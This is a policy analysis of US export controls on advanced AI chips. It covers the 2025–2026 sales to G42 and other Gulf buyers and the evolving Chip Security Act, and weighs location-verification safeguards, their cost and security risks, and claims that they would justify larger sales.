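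The Commerce Department made its November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish the requirements. It said only that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them and would monitor compliance. The requirements might include a location check, but nobody outside the two governments and the companies can tell how much protection the United States received in return for the sale. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which supports expanding in the Gulf, also supports making the requirements public.

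G42 keeps its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed under the guidance of both governments. G42 says its safeguards include controls on physical and computer access, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and the separation of regulated equipment from the rest. These measures are sound, and most are standard in secure data centres. They show that G42 is careful, but they depend on its good faith, because its own staff control access and keep the logs.

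In February 2026 G42 announced plans for something closer to a technical guarantee, a "Common Operating Picture" that would give American officials a continuous view of where its chips were and who controlled them. The system would also use cryptography to track work on the chips down to the level of tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. The next day Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before Congress as a possible model for large companies (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He also called it voluntary.

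If it worked, this system would address a weakness of the signed ping, which can show that a chip is in Abu Dhabi but not whose model it is running. A reliable record of the work might show both. Its value depends on who controls the record. G42's announcement does not explain who would hold the cryptographic keys, or whether an outsider could detect a job that G42 had kept out of the log. If G42 holds the keys and runs the logging software, American officials would be relying on G42's own account of how the chips were used.

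The sales also went ahead before the system was in place. BIS had approved G42's 35,000 chips three months before the announcement. After a meeting on 26 March 2026, the State Department said G42's secure environment was operational but G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the Common Operating Picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The first chips arrived six weeks later. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* has since described the system as a pilot, and the July rule does not mention it. On the public record, no Gulf sale has depended on a hardware guarantee.

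### The case for trusting the operators

Much of the case for selling to the Gulf depends on American companies running most of the capacity. Under the draft deal, they would have received 400,000 of the 500,000 chips a year. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, stressed that American companies would operate the data centres and offer American-managed cloud services across the region. Even a cluster that G42 builds may have an American customer. Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt, is for OpenAI, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

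Unlike the shell companies behind most smuggling, an American operator such as Microsoft cannot vanish once the chips have gone, and it could lose its American business, government contracts and future licences. Microsoft has also met licence conditions before, which it says took substantial work on cybersecurity and national security. BIS can investigate such companies at their head offices in the United States without a foreign government's help.

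The equipment is also hard to steal. Nvidia sells its largest Blackwell systems as liquid-cooled racks, each holding 72 GPUs and weighing more than a tonne. That puts 35,000 chips in about 490 racks, which an inspector could count in a day. Anyone diverting a hundred racks would have to disconnect them, truck them past the site's guards and leave an obvious gap. The risk is much lower than with a few crates of chips passing through a warehouse, provided the inspector can tell real machines from dummies. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who could do the counting.

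Supporters also argue that the Emirati government has good reasons to keep its word. It has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and depends on American weapons and defence cooperation. Its embassy points to a record of handling sensitive technology, including the 2009 agreement on civilian nuclear energy and its long ownership of GlobalFoundries, which makes classified chips for the American military. The UAE also fought alongside the United States against Iran in 2026, carrying out dozens of airstrikes and intercepting hundreds of missiles. An American official told the Wall Street Journal that this had shown the White House that the UAE was a reliable ally.

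Finally, supporters argue that if the Gulf states cannot buy American chips, they will build on Chinese ones, and the United States will lose both the sales and its influence. In July 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned against new export controls that would hold back American AI services abroad and suggested repeating the UAE deal elsewhere, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). The Middle East Institute expects the side with the most computing power to lead in AI, and argues that the Gulf has the money and energy to add capacity quickly. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made the same point about power in January 2026 when he called the UAE and G42 critical partners, as AAP's *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners* reported.

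### G42's Chinese ties and the other objections

Trust in the operator is hardest to defend for G42. According to the Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale*, the company built its infrastructure with Chinese firms including Huawei, the telecommunications and chip company under US sanctions. G42 also worked with the genetics company BGI, which, like Huawei, is on the US government's blacklist, and American officials considered adding G42 itself.

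The most serious allegation is that G42 gave Huawei technology which China then used to increase the range of its air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that American intelligence agencies had learned of this in 2022. Middle East Eye noted that the newspaper relied on two sources for the transfer to Huawei. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from a Washington think tank that opposed the chip exports, identified the technology as flight software. The intelligence is not public, so outsiders cannot check it. If it is right, G42 gave Huawei militarily useful software, and the export rules are meant to stop it from doing roughly the same with chips.

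G42 says it has changed. It agreed to sell its Chinese holdings to get American technology, and in April 2024 it signed a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft that came with an assurance agreement developed with the US and UAE governments. According to the UAE Embassy, the agreement sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the company had spent more than two years building a record as a reliable partner. The Senate Democrats reply that G42 reportedly moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm and did not really give them up. Their report is partisan, but the underlying point is fair. Although the 2022 allegation predates the new standards, the same chairman and chief executive are in charge.

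The argument about heavy racks has a different weakness, because it addresses the risk of theft but not of remote access. Freifeld reported that G42's licences were contentious inside the US government partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. If a GB300 does the work of three to five H100s, two to four racks would reach the threshold of about 750 H100s in BIS's November 2026 rule. An inspector could confirm that all 490 racks were in place without learning who was using those few.

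Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been a great partner in the war with Iran, but that this did not mean it could keep a data centre secure. The UAE government's goodwill would not stop a Chinese intelligence service from recruiting a technician, or end smuggling outside the approved sites. CSIS prefers rewarding trusted buyers to putting mandates on chips, but it still named the UAE, Malaysia and Hong Kong as key diversion hubs.

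The claim that refusing to sell would push the Gulf towards China is hard to test, because it depends on how many good chips Chinese firms could spare for export. The UAE's conduct gives the claim only limited support. G42 waited a year for its first batch of chips, and when they arrived the UAE's ambassador said his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. This is weak evidence, since he was speaking to a Washington audience with more chips on the way, but it does not suggest a buyer about to leave. More importantly, the United States could have sold the chips on condition that their location and use were checked. G42 offered to verify the location of its chips and track their use, so it would probably have accepted that condition.

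Critics also doubt that Washington would enforce the promises. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million for a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, linked that investment to the July rule. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the family or the company. Whether or not the investment influenced the rule, enforcement is a concern because the main penalty for a broken promise is that American officials stop approving chips. That threat is much weaker if officials have diplomatic or private reasons to keep approving sales.

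The July rule weakened that penalty further. While G42 needed licences, BIS could release chips in batches and hold back the next one if something looked wrong. Its officials could also debate each application, but a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for that. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and argued that the rule would strengthen AI security. BIS can still remove a company from the approved list, but only the approvals of G42 and Core42 have an expiry date. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template if the United States offers similar treatment to other Gulf states and strategic partners.

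## The Chip Security Act and the case for trading safeguards for wider sales

The Gulf sales depended on who would run the chips and what their governments promised. The Chip Security Act would legally require a safeguard on AI chips exported for data-centre use, including those for G42 and the other Emirati buyers that no longer need a licence. Its Senate sponsor also presented it as a way to sell more chips to more countries. Whether it would increase sales depends on clauses that lawmakers rewrote several times before the Act was added to the annual defence bill.

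### How the text changed

Senator Cotton's original bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 8 May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department (BIS's parent department) 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every controlled AI chip sent abroad. Licence holders would have had to report promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department would have studied stronger safeguards, including ways to check what work a chip was doing and to change how a stolen chip functioned. If Commerce found any of these appropriate, it would have had to require them within two more years.

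The House companion followed a week later. The U.S. Congress record lists eight sponsors, four from each party, led by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican.

By 15 July 2025 House drafters had loosened the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) moved the first deadline from 180 days to one year and listed examples of acceptable safeguards, including site audits and declarations by American companies. At the end of August Huizenga drafted an amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, to attach the Act to that year's defence bill, but it did not become law.

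The bill moved forward again in the House in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to the indictment. The Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* described defendants who allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. It also cited a case involving 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million, though at more than $280,000 each these were more likely servers holding several chips.

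The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March, Bloomberg Government reported. In late June Huizenga offered a revised version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as an amendment to the new defence bill. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

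A scandal at Nvidia then strengthened support for tighter chip controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces the crisis to a New York Times report that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China.

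When Senator Scott gave his approval on 3 December, Eastland's sources said that the three chip measures in the package had changed only minimally. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the June amendment, which differs a good deal from Cotton's bill, is the best available guide to what Congress will vote on.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First safeguards become compulsory | Within 180 days | Within one year |
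| What a safeguard must show | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require reports of failed checks |
| Study of ways to check a chip's work or alter stolen chips | Compulsory | Not listed |
| Stronger safeguards that Commerce finds appropriate | Compulsory within two years of the study | Optional, within two years of the study |
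| Estimate of the cost of defeating safeguards | Within one year | Within two years |
| First advice on looser country limits | Within two years | Within 210 days |
| Waiver | None | Yes, on three conditions |

### What would count as a safeguard

The June amendment gives Commerce four kinds of safeguard to choose from:

- **Site audits.** Someone periodically audits or counts the chips at the buyer's approved site.
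- **Company declarations.** A company periodically confirms that all its chips are accounted for. It must be American, a subsidiary of an American company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable.
- **Ping-based location verification.** A trusted landmark server times the chip's replies, using secure software or firmware.
- **Other methods.** Commerce can accept any method or combination that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone illegally to a prohibited destination.

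A chip needs only one of these, so it could comply without any new on-chip feature. Suppose Microsoft sends 10,000 Blackwell chips to its own data centre in Abu Dhabi, counts them every six months and sends BIS a signed statement that all of them are there. The chips comply if Commerce is satisfied that Microsoft keeps them under continuous and secure control, even though they are the same chips Microsoft would install in Virginia and don't have to respond to a ping.

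Some of the Act's supporters describe something stricter. *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from the advocacy group FDD Action, describes a requirement that chipmakers adopt "technical security measures". According to Eastland, Senator Warren told reporters that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged". Commerce could require this by rule, but the June amendment would not force it to. Eastland's own description, "location tracking or inventory monitoring", is closer to the text.

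The 2025 draft accepted company declarations only from American companies and their subsidiaries, which had to keep secure control of the chips and their operation. The 2026 amendment extends that control to repair and disposal, which is sensible because broken chips are easy to lose on the way to a workshop. But it also accepts declarations from any other company that Commerce has "determined" to be reliable. Its detailed condition about secure control names only American companies, so a foreign operator's obligations are unclear. G42 might qualify as a reliable company, or as an American one if it completes the change of status that BIS wants by April 2027.

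The audit option leaves a similar gap, because the definition does not specify who counts the chips. A count by a BIS inspector would be much stronger evidence than one by the owner's staff. The audits must be "periodic", but Rehman objects that this does not require them to be random.

The Commerce Department may set different requirements for different regions and companies, according to the risk of diversion. For example, it could accept declarations from large American cloud companies but require both pings and independent audits from newer operators in Southeast Asia. That would be reasonable, but because the department would set the requirements, a later secretary could change them.

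Whatever safeguard Commerce chooses would have to do less than under Cotton's bill. It would only have to show whether a chip had gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country that Commerce named. This is easier to prove than an exact location, because a ping only has to rule out the prohibited countries. However, a chip moved without permission from Kuala Lumpur to Bangkok could still pass, even if it was on its way to China.

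The requirement also largely leaves out remote access. In its first study, Commerce would have to look for ways to verify whether a chip had been "illegally diverted or accessed", but the compulsory safeguards cover only diversion. Other measures, such as BIS's November 2026 rule or the remote-access provisions that Eastland reports in the AI Overwatch Act, would have to cover rented computing power.

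### Deadlines, limits and the waiver

The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026 and the final text kept the June schedule, Commerce would have to act by the following dates.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2027 | Report on the planned safeguards, with any advice on looser country limits |
| 27 September 2027 | Proposed rule |
| 31 December 2027 | Final rule and first compulsory safeguards |
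| 31 December 2028 | Study of stronger safeguards, including the cost of defeating them |
| 31 December 2030 | Any requirement for stronger safeguards, if the study took the full two years |

Rehman points out that these are maximum times and that Commerce could move faster. However, it would have few extra staff to do so. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that BIS would need ten more full-time employees under the March version, at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million in total through 2031. Their work would include writing the regulations, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing the reports to Congress. Ten people could not also inspect data centres around the world, so exporters, buyers or hired firms would probably do most audits.

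Chips shipped before the final rule would be a larger gap. The requirement applies only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so a chip that reached Abu Dhabi in mid-2027 and stayed there would need no safeguard under the Act. There could be many such chips, because there is already no published limit on how many the UAE's approved buyers can purchase. Commerce could narrow the gap by using its power to verify where exported chips are and to keep a register of their locations and users. The June amendment would let it demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. But the Act would not require Commerce to use these powers.

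Under the amendment, the Act also could not be read as directing Commerce to require safeguards that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch (a means of shutting the chip down remotely) or geofencing (which stops it working outside a permitted area). The same would apply to location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. These clauses would not ban Commerce from requiring such measures, since they would leave its other enforcement powers intact, but in practice they would give chipmakers a strong argument against any rule that went further than the Act.

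They would also affect the stronger hardware that researchers have proposed. A tamper-resistant enclosure might be allowed if its purpose was to protect a chip's key and not to locate the chip, but a device that disabled itself when opened would look much more like a kill switch.

Commerce could waive any of the Act's requirements if it determined that the safeguards unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips sold without such safeguards. It would also have to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis, but it would not need Congress's approval.

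The three conditions are demanding if Commerce applies them honestly. Under the July 2025 draft, Commerce would first have had to issue a rule extending American controls to foreign-made chips, and could have waived the safeguards only if that rule proved insufficient. The current version no longer requires Commerce to issue that rule first, which makes the waiver easier to grant.

### The clause behind the bargain

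The idea that safeguards could lead to larger sales was in the Act from the beginning. The May 2025 bill opened with a "sense of Congress", a statement of lawmakers' views that creates no legal duty. It expressed the hope that detecting smuggling would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and let more countries receive "streamlined and larger shipments". The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* still quoted this language after the committee vote in March 2026. The June amendment has no sense of Congress and does not mention larger shipments.

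Only one operative clause in the Act links safeguards to wider sales. When Commerce reports to Congress on safeguards, it must include "any recommendations" for changing export controls to allow more flexibility about which countries may receive chips with safeguards. Commerce could comply by recommending nothing. If it did recommend looser limits, BIS would still have to write a new rule or approve more licences to put them into effect.

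BIS already has the power to do both. It removed the licence requirement for G42 in July 2026 without any published requirement for on-chip checks, and the Act would neither have helped nor prevented this. The clause would add a regular, public occasion for an administration to argue for wider sales, since the same advice would be due with each later report.

The July 2025 draft came closer to an exchange. It directed Commerce to develop incentives for companies to adopt stronger safeguards and gave faster licence processing as an example. Getting a licence months earlier is worth a good deal of money to chipmakers and buyers. The June amendment still directs Commerce to develop incentives but no longer gives faster licensing as an example.

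The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee's version of the Act to increase the number of export licences that BIS denied, though only for "very few additional people and entities". That does not rule out wider sales later, since the office was estimating costs to the government, not the effect on trade. Still, the forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Act, on its own, trades safeguards for wider sales.

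The politics around the measure have also changed. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that the United States needs to be confident exported chips do not reach the Chinese military. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the Act would make it harder to steal American chips. Neither mentioned larger shipments. Congress is now considering the Act alongside the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and many backers of the Chip Security Act want both. They see the safeguards as a way to enforce limits and have no reason to offer wider sales in return.

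### The order of the advice and the estimate

Both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the Act would require Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating safeguards "at-scale", meaning on many chips. This is the provision most relevant to trading safeguards for wider sales, because the estimate would show whether a smuggler could profit by getting around a check.

The cost of an attack has two parts. There is a fixed cost, F, to find a weakness and work out how to exploit it, and a cost, v, to apply the method to each chip. For N chips:

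cost per chip = F / N + v

If finding a flaw costs $5 million and using it costs $500 a chip, an attack on 100 chips costs $50,500 per chip, which is more than the estimated price of a GB300 in the November 2025 Gulf sales, about $29,000. The cost falls to $3,000 per chip for 2,000 chips and about $640 for 35,000. If a diverted chip sells for $10,000 more than its legal price, and smuggling has no other costs, the attack is profitable once smugglers can divert about 530 chips.

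Now suppose that the attacker has to open each chip in a laboratory at a cost of $12,000. The attack is never profitable at that premium, however many chips are on sale. These figures are invented, but they show why a regulator needs to know whether the attacker's main cost is fixed or per chip. Larger sales weaken the safeguard if the main cost is fixed, because the attacker can spread it over more chips, but they do much less harm if it is per chip. A state might attack the chips even at a loss, so an estimate of the attack's profitability would be a better guide to commercial smugglers than to an intelligence service.

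Cotton's bill would have required Commerce to produce this estimate within a year and give its first advice on looser country limits within two. Under the June amendment, the first advice is due after 210 days, before Commerce has proposed a rule, and the estimate is due after two years. On the dates in the table, Commerce could recommend wider sales 17 months before it had to estimate the cost of defeating the safeguards that justified them.

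Commerce would have to consider some of this earlier. Its first report must recommend safeguards that would "effectively" detect smuggling, and must also identify research that could make them more robust. A careful department would ask how easily someone could defeat the safeguards, but Commerce could call a method effective based only on evidence from honest users, whose chips all respond correctly. From the second year on, the estimate and the recommendations would arrive together, which is better.

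The estimate may also leave out some safeguards. It covers tampering with the chips and getting around the stronger methods that Commerce is studying. Commerce could read that as excluding the cost of bribing an auditor or falsifying a company declaration, which may be the cheapest attacks. The amendment requires an unclassified report but allows a classified annex, so the public may see only part of the estimate.

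### The supporters' case

Supporters argue that when BIS receives a large order from a third country, it must either refuse one that is probably legitimate or approve it without being able to track the chips. A check after delivery would let BIS correct some of its mistakes by stopping a second shipment if part of the first disappears.

Senator Tom Cotton argued in his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025) that with better security the United States could "continue to expand access to U.S. technology" without harming national security. His office said the annual recommendations would streamline shipments to more countries.

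A simple calculation shows how much this could be worth. Suppose that BIS allows a country to buy 20,000 chips a year and smugglers divert 5% of them, or 1,000 chips. If a safeguard cut the share to 1%, BIS could allow 100,000 chips and lose no more than before:

sales allowed = loss tolerated / share diverted = 1,000 / 0.01 = 100,000

Honest buyers would get nearly 99,000 chips instead of 19,000, and American companies would sell five times as many. Countries that are not among the closest US allies would gain the most, because that is where BIS most needs a way to tell honest buyers from smugglers.

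The cost of the checks is a small obstacle. Estimates for a network of landmark servers ranged from $25 to $125 per chip per year for 100,000 chips, less than half of 1% of the price of a GB300. The Congressional Budget Office expected exporters to have most of the information Commerce would request, and put the cost to companies that need no licence below its threshold of $214 million a year. Chipmakers dispute that the burden is small, mainly because they fear losing customers and creating new weaknesses.

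The case for safeguards does not require them to be perfect, and the Foundation for American Innovation does not claim that software checks are. Most smuggling so far has relied on simple methods, such as false labels and shell companies. Someone who can use a hair dryer to relabel a server may not be able to extract a secret key from a chip. Even a moderately good ping would stop some smugglers and force others to spend more, and each failed check would give investigators a lead.

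Nvidia has also weakened one objection to chip tracking. Eastland notes that an industry group to which Nvidia belongs had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, yet the company has now decided to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. The June amendment requires Commerce to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, and a tool already in commercial use would be good evidence of feasibility, at least for the newer chips it supports.

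### From a cheap deterrent to larger sales

These arguments make a good case for adopting safeguards at the present level of sales. A check that costs $125 a year and catches even a few diverted chips is probably worth having. If someone defeats it, the United States is roughly where it would have been without the check, provided that BIS has kept up its other enforcement.

Using the same check to justify larger sales requires much more of it. BIS would be relying on the safeguard to hold down losses among chips that it would otherwise not have sold. The calculation above assumed that the safeguard worked. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that someone has defeated it unnoticed, and that in this case smugglers divert 20% of the chips because officials trust the results and have relaxed their other checks. The expected share diverted is then:

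0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

On 100,000 chips, the expected loss is 2,900, nearly three times the loss before the bargain. To keep the expected loss at 1,000, BIS could sell only about 34,500 chips, which is still more than the original 20,000. If the chance of an undetected failure were above about 21%, BIS would have to sell fewer than 20,000 to stay within that limit.

These numbers are all assumptions, and changing them would change the limit. If officials kept up their other checks and the share of chips diverted returned only to 5% after the safeguard failed, BIS could allow about 71,000 chips. BIS can therefore raise the limit further if it adds the safeguard to inspections and investigations than if it replaces them with the safeguard. Nobody has published a good estimate of the number that affects the limit most.

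The Act's flexible definition makes the inference even weaker. Commerce could recommend looser limits for chips with "chip security mechanisms", and a company's declaration counts as one. A declaration from Microsoft may well justify a larger shipment, since Microsoft has a lot to lose by lying. The same declaration from a new data-centre company in Malaysia would add little to the promise it made when it applied for a licence. A regulator who treated both declarations as safeguards would allow more sales to the Malaysian company on almost no new evidence.

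Supporters could correctly answer that Commerce may vary its requirements by country and company, and would have strong reason to demand more of the second one. This is the best argument for leaving the choice to the department. But the soundness of the bargain would then depend on officials who also promote American chip exports. The Act would require those officials to write a report before they had tested the safeguards, and would let them decide whether to wait for the test results before allowing larger sales.

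## The case that mandated safeguards would cost sales and security

Opponents of the Chip Security Act argue that a government mandate would push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers and give hackers a new way into American chips. They reject supporters' assumptions that a safeguard costs little and does no harm to buyers who obey the rules.

Most of the organised opposition comes from trade associations. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed smuggling in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) but refused to support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" on-chip mechanisms. He warned that rushing costly and unproven features into law could undermine trust in American chips worldwide. By November 2026 industry executives expected mandatory tracking to discourage export deals, according to a Wall Street Journal report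 in Hindustan Times, *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The measures could also hurt Nvidia's competitor AMD, and companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI that want to build data centres abroad.

### Whether the checks are feasible

The claim that tracking may be infeasible has not held up well. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who cosponsors the Act, said in May 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses similar technology to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

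The House committee's version of the Act, which Rehman quotes, requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are already feasible. Commerce could accept site audits instead of on-chip safeguards. Neuffer's objection to on-chip mandates therefore applies more to Senator Cotton's original bill than to the text the committee passed later that March.

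His objection that the safeguards are "untested" is harder to answer. Neither Alphabet's system nor the H100 prototype has been tested against owners who want to deceive it. Alphabet owns both its chips and its data centres, so it has little reason to cheat its own system.

Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law doubts that the checks would work on a large scale. He points out that an owner can easily fake a location that the chip reports or that an outsider infers from the layout of the network. He also considers timing a chip's replies complex and often unreliable for finding its precise position. That is a fair criticism, but the Act's safeguards only need to show whether a chip has gone to a prohibited country. A timed reply can show that a chip in Abu Dhabi is not in Shenzhen without identifying the building it is in.

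The lack of testing also weakens the case for approving the larger shipments that chipmakers want. If nobody knows how well the checks work against a determined owner, BIS has little basis for relying on them.

### How Nvidia's position changed

In May 2025, after travelling to the Gulf with President Trump, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He told reporters that the company's largest systems weighed nearly two tons and that customers monitored themselves carefully, according to Fortune.

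That year Nvidia also told congressional staffers that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fool it, according to former staffers who spoke to Semafor. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) summarises their account. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer called backdoors and kill switches "a gift to hackers" in a blog post. Reuters understood the post to oppose location verification too, although a timed ping is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch.

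Four months later, Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software, which it had been demonstrating privately for months. One former staffer accused the company of lying to Congress. Nvidia's claim that tracking needed entirely new technology was at best badly wrong, but its warning that someone could fool a location check may still be right.

Foster gave a similar account in November 2026. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the Act's requirements by saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it. This is the recollection of one lawmaker who supports the bill, but Nvidia's own product makes it believable.

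In early October 2026 Nvidia was still playing down the problem, telling MIT Technology Review that authorities and the media had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing power China already had, Infobae reported. But the diversion that investigators and reporters have found is only a minimum. Bloomberg later reported that Nvidia had underreported its sales to Megaspeed to the US government by about 50,000 chips, according to Freedom Bunker.

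The scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive changed Nvidia's tone. On 30 November the company required foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. According to IANS, it also said it trusted Congress to work with the administration to limit which chips, and how many, could go to countries of concern. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard, called this openness "a notable shift".

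On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also described Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, according to Sözcü's *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*. A year earlier, Nvidia had declined to say whether the tool could help with that.

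Nvidia has still not endorsed a mandate that covers all foreign buyers and lets Commerce choose the method. Its past resistance also went beyond on-chip features. In January 2026, during talks about selling H200 chips to China, its general counsel, Tim Teter, objected to a condition that sellers identify their cloud customers before shipping. He called it a deal-killer, according to Freedom Bunker. The condition would have posed no cybersecurity risk to the chip, so the company's motives were at least partly commercial.

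Teter also helped direct the Semiconductor Industry Association's lobbying, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. A former official of the association told CBS that people grew frustrated with it for echoing Nvidia. The association's doubts about feasibility therefore don't independently confirm Nvidia's, though its objections could still be right, and other chipmakers sit on its board.

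### A new way into the chip

The cybersecurity objection is that mandated safeguards could put American systems at risk, because chipmakers sell the same products at home and abroad. O'Grady warns that a hacker who found a flaw in a mandated location feature could learn where chips were in American government, military and infrastructure systems, and might also be able to disrupt or disable the chips. Older chips could keep the flaw after chipmakers had fixed newer ones, leaving security teams with more equipment to protect.

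He was arguing against early versions of the Act, which would have required officials to study ways to change how stolen chips functioned. He thought this could lead to a kill switch in every advanced chip American companies sold. If a hospital or a power company relied on such chips without a backup, an attacker who triggered the switch could put lives at risk.

Much of this argument concerns shutting chips down, which a location ping cannot do. The ping only lets a landmark server identify the chip and time its response, not read the customer's data. Security specialists cited by TRT World say developers can build location checks without compromising the chip or its customers' confidentiality.

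There is still some risk, because new code may contain mistakes and the chip must process messages from outside. The records may be a bigger worry. A registry showing where every exported AI chip is would be valuable to a thief or a foreign intelligence service, so BIS would need to protect it well. Commerce could at least leave chips in the United States out of the registry, since the Act covers only exports and transfers abroad.

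O'Grady also expects safeguards to need extra components and power, and to slow AI development by reducing the chips' performance. This is unlikely to matter for pings, which Nvidia could add through a firmware update. If a chip took 10 milliseconds to sign each reply, 100 replies a week would take one second. The objection is stronger against a separate guarantee processor, such as the flexHEG design.

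A remote shutdown or a licence to run is much more dangerous than a ping system. Under one version, a chip would work only while its owner kept renewing its licence. Suppose 100,000 chips each need a new licence every seven days and renewals are spread evenly over the week. If an attacker knocked out the licence server, about 14,300 chips would stop each day, and after a week none would be working. If the same attack hit a ping server, BIS would lose a week of readings, but the chips would keep running.

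If the regulator chose a longer licence, the operator would have more time to repair the server before an outage affected honest owners, but a stolen chip could also run for longer. With a 90-day licence, a smuggler might get almost three months of use from each chip.

Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, proposed both location checks and time-limited licences. The Chip Security Act covers only the checks, and the June 2026 amendment says that it should not be read as directing Commerce to require kill switches. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose next year that advanced processors verify a licence before connecting. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to suspect that location checks will lead to licensing.

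O'Grady gives the example of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while still letting the government decrypt them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the chip, and the government's support for it faded. Only one commercial phone ever used it.

Blaze showed that users could forge the data field meant to give the government access, and so keep the encryption while shutting the government out. O'Grady describes the flaw as one that let unauthorised people in through the backdoor, but the case is better evidence that a clever owner can defeat a mandated feature than that the feature exposes honest users. The hacking of American telephone companies that came to light in 2024 supports O'Grady's fear better, because Chinese hackers obtained some of the information those companies had collected for court-ordered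 surveillance. However, the surveillance system was built to give the government access to people's communications, which a ping would not do.

### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

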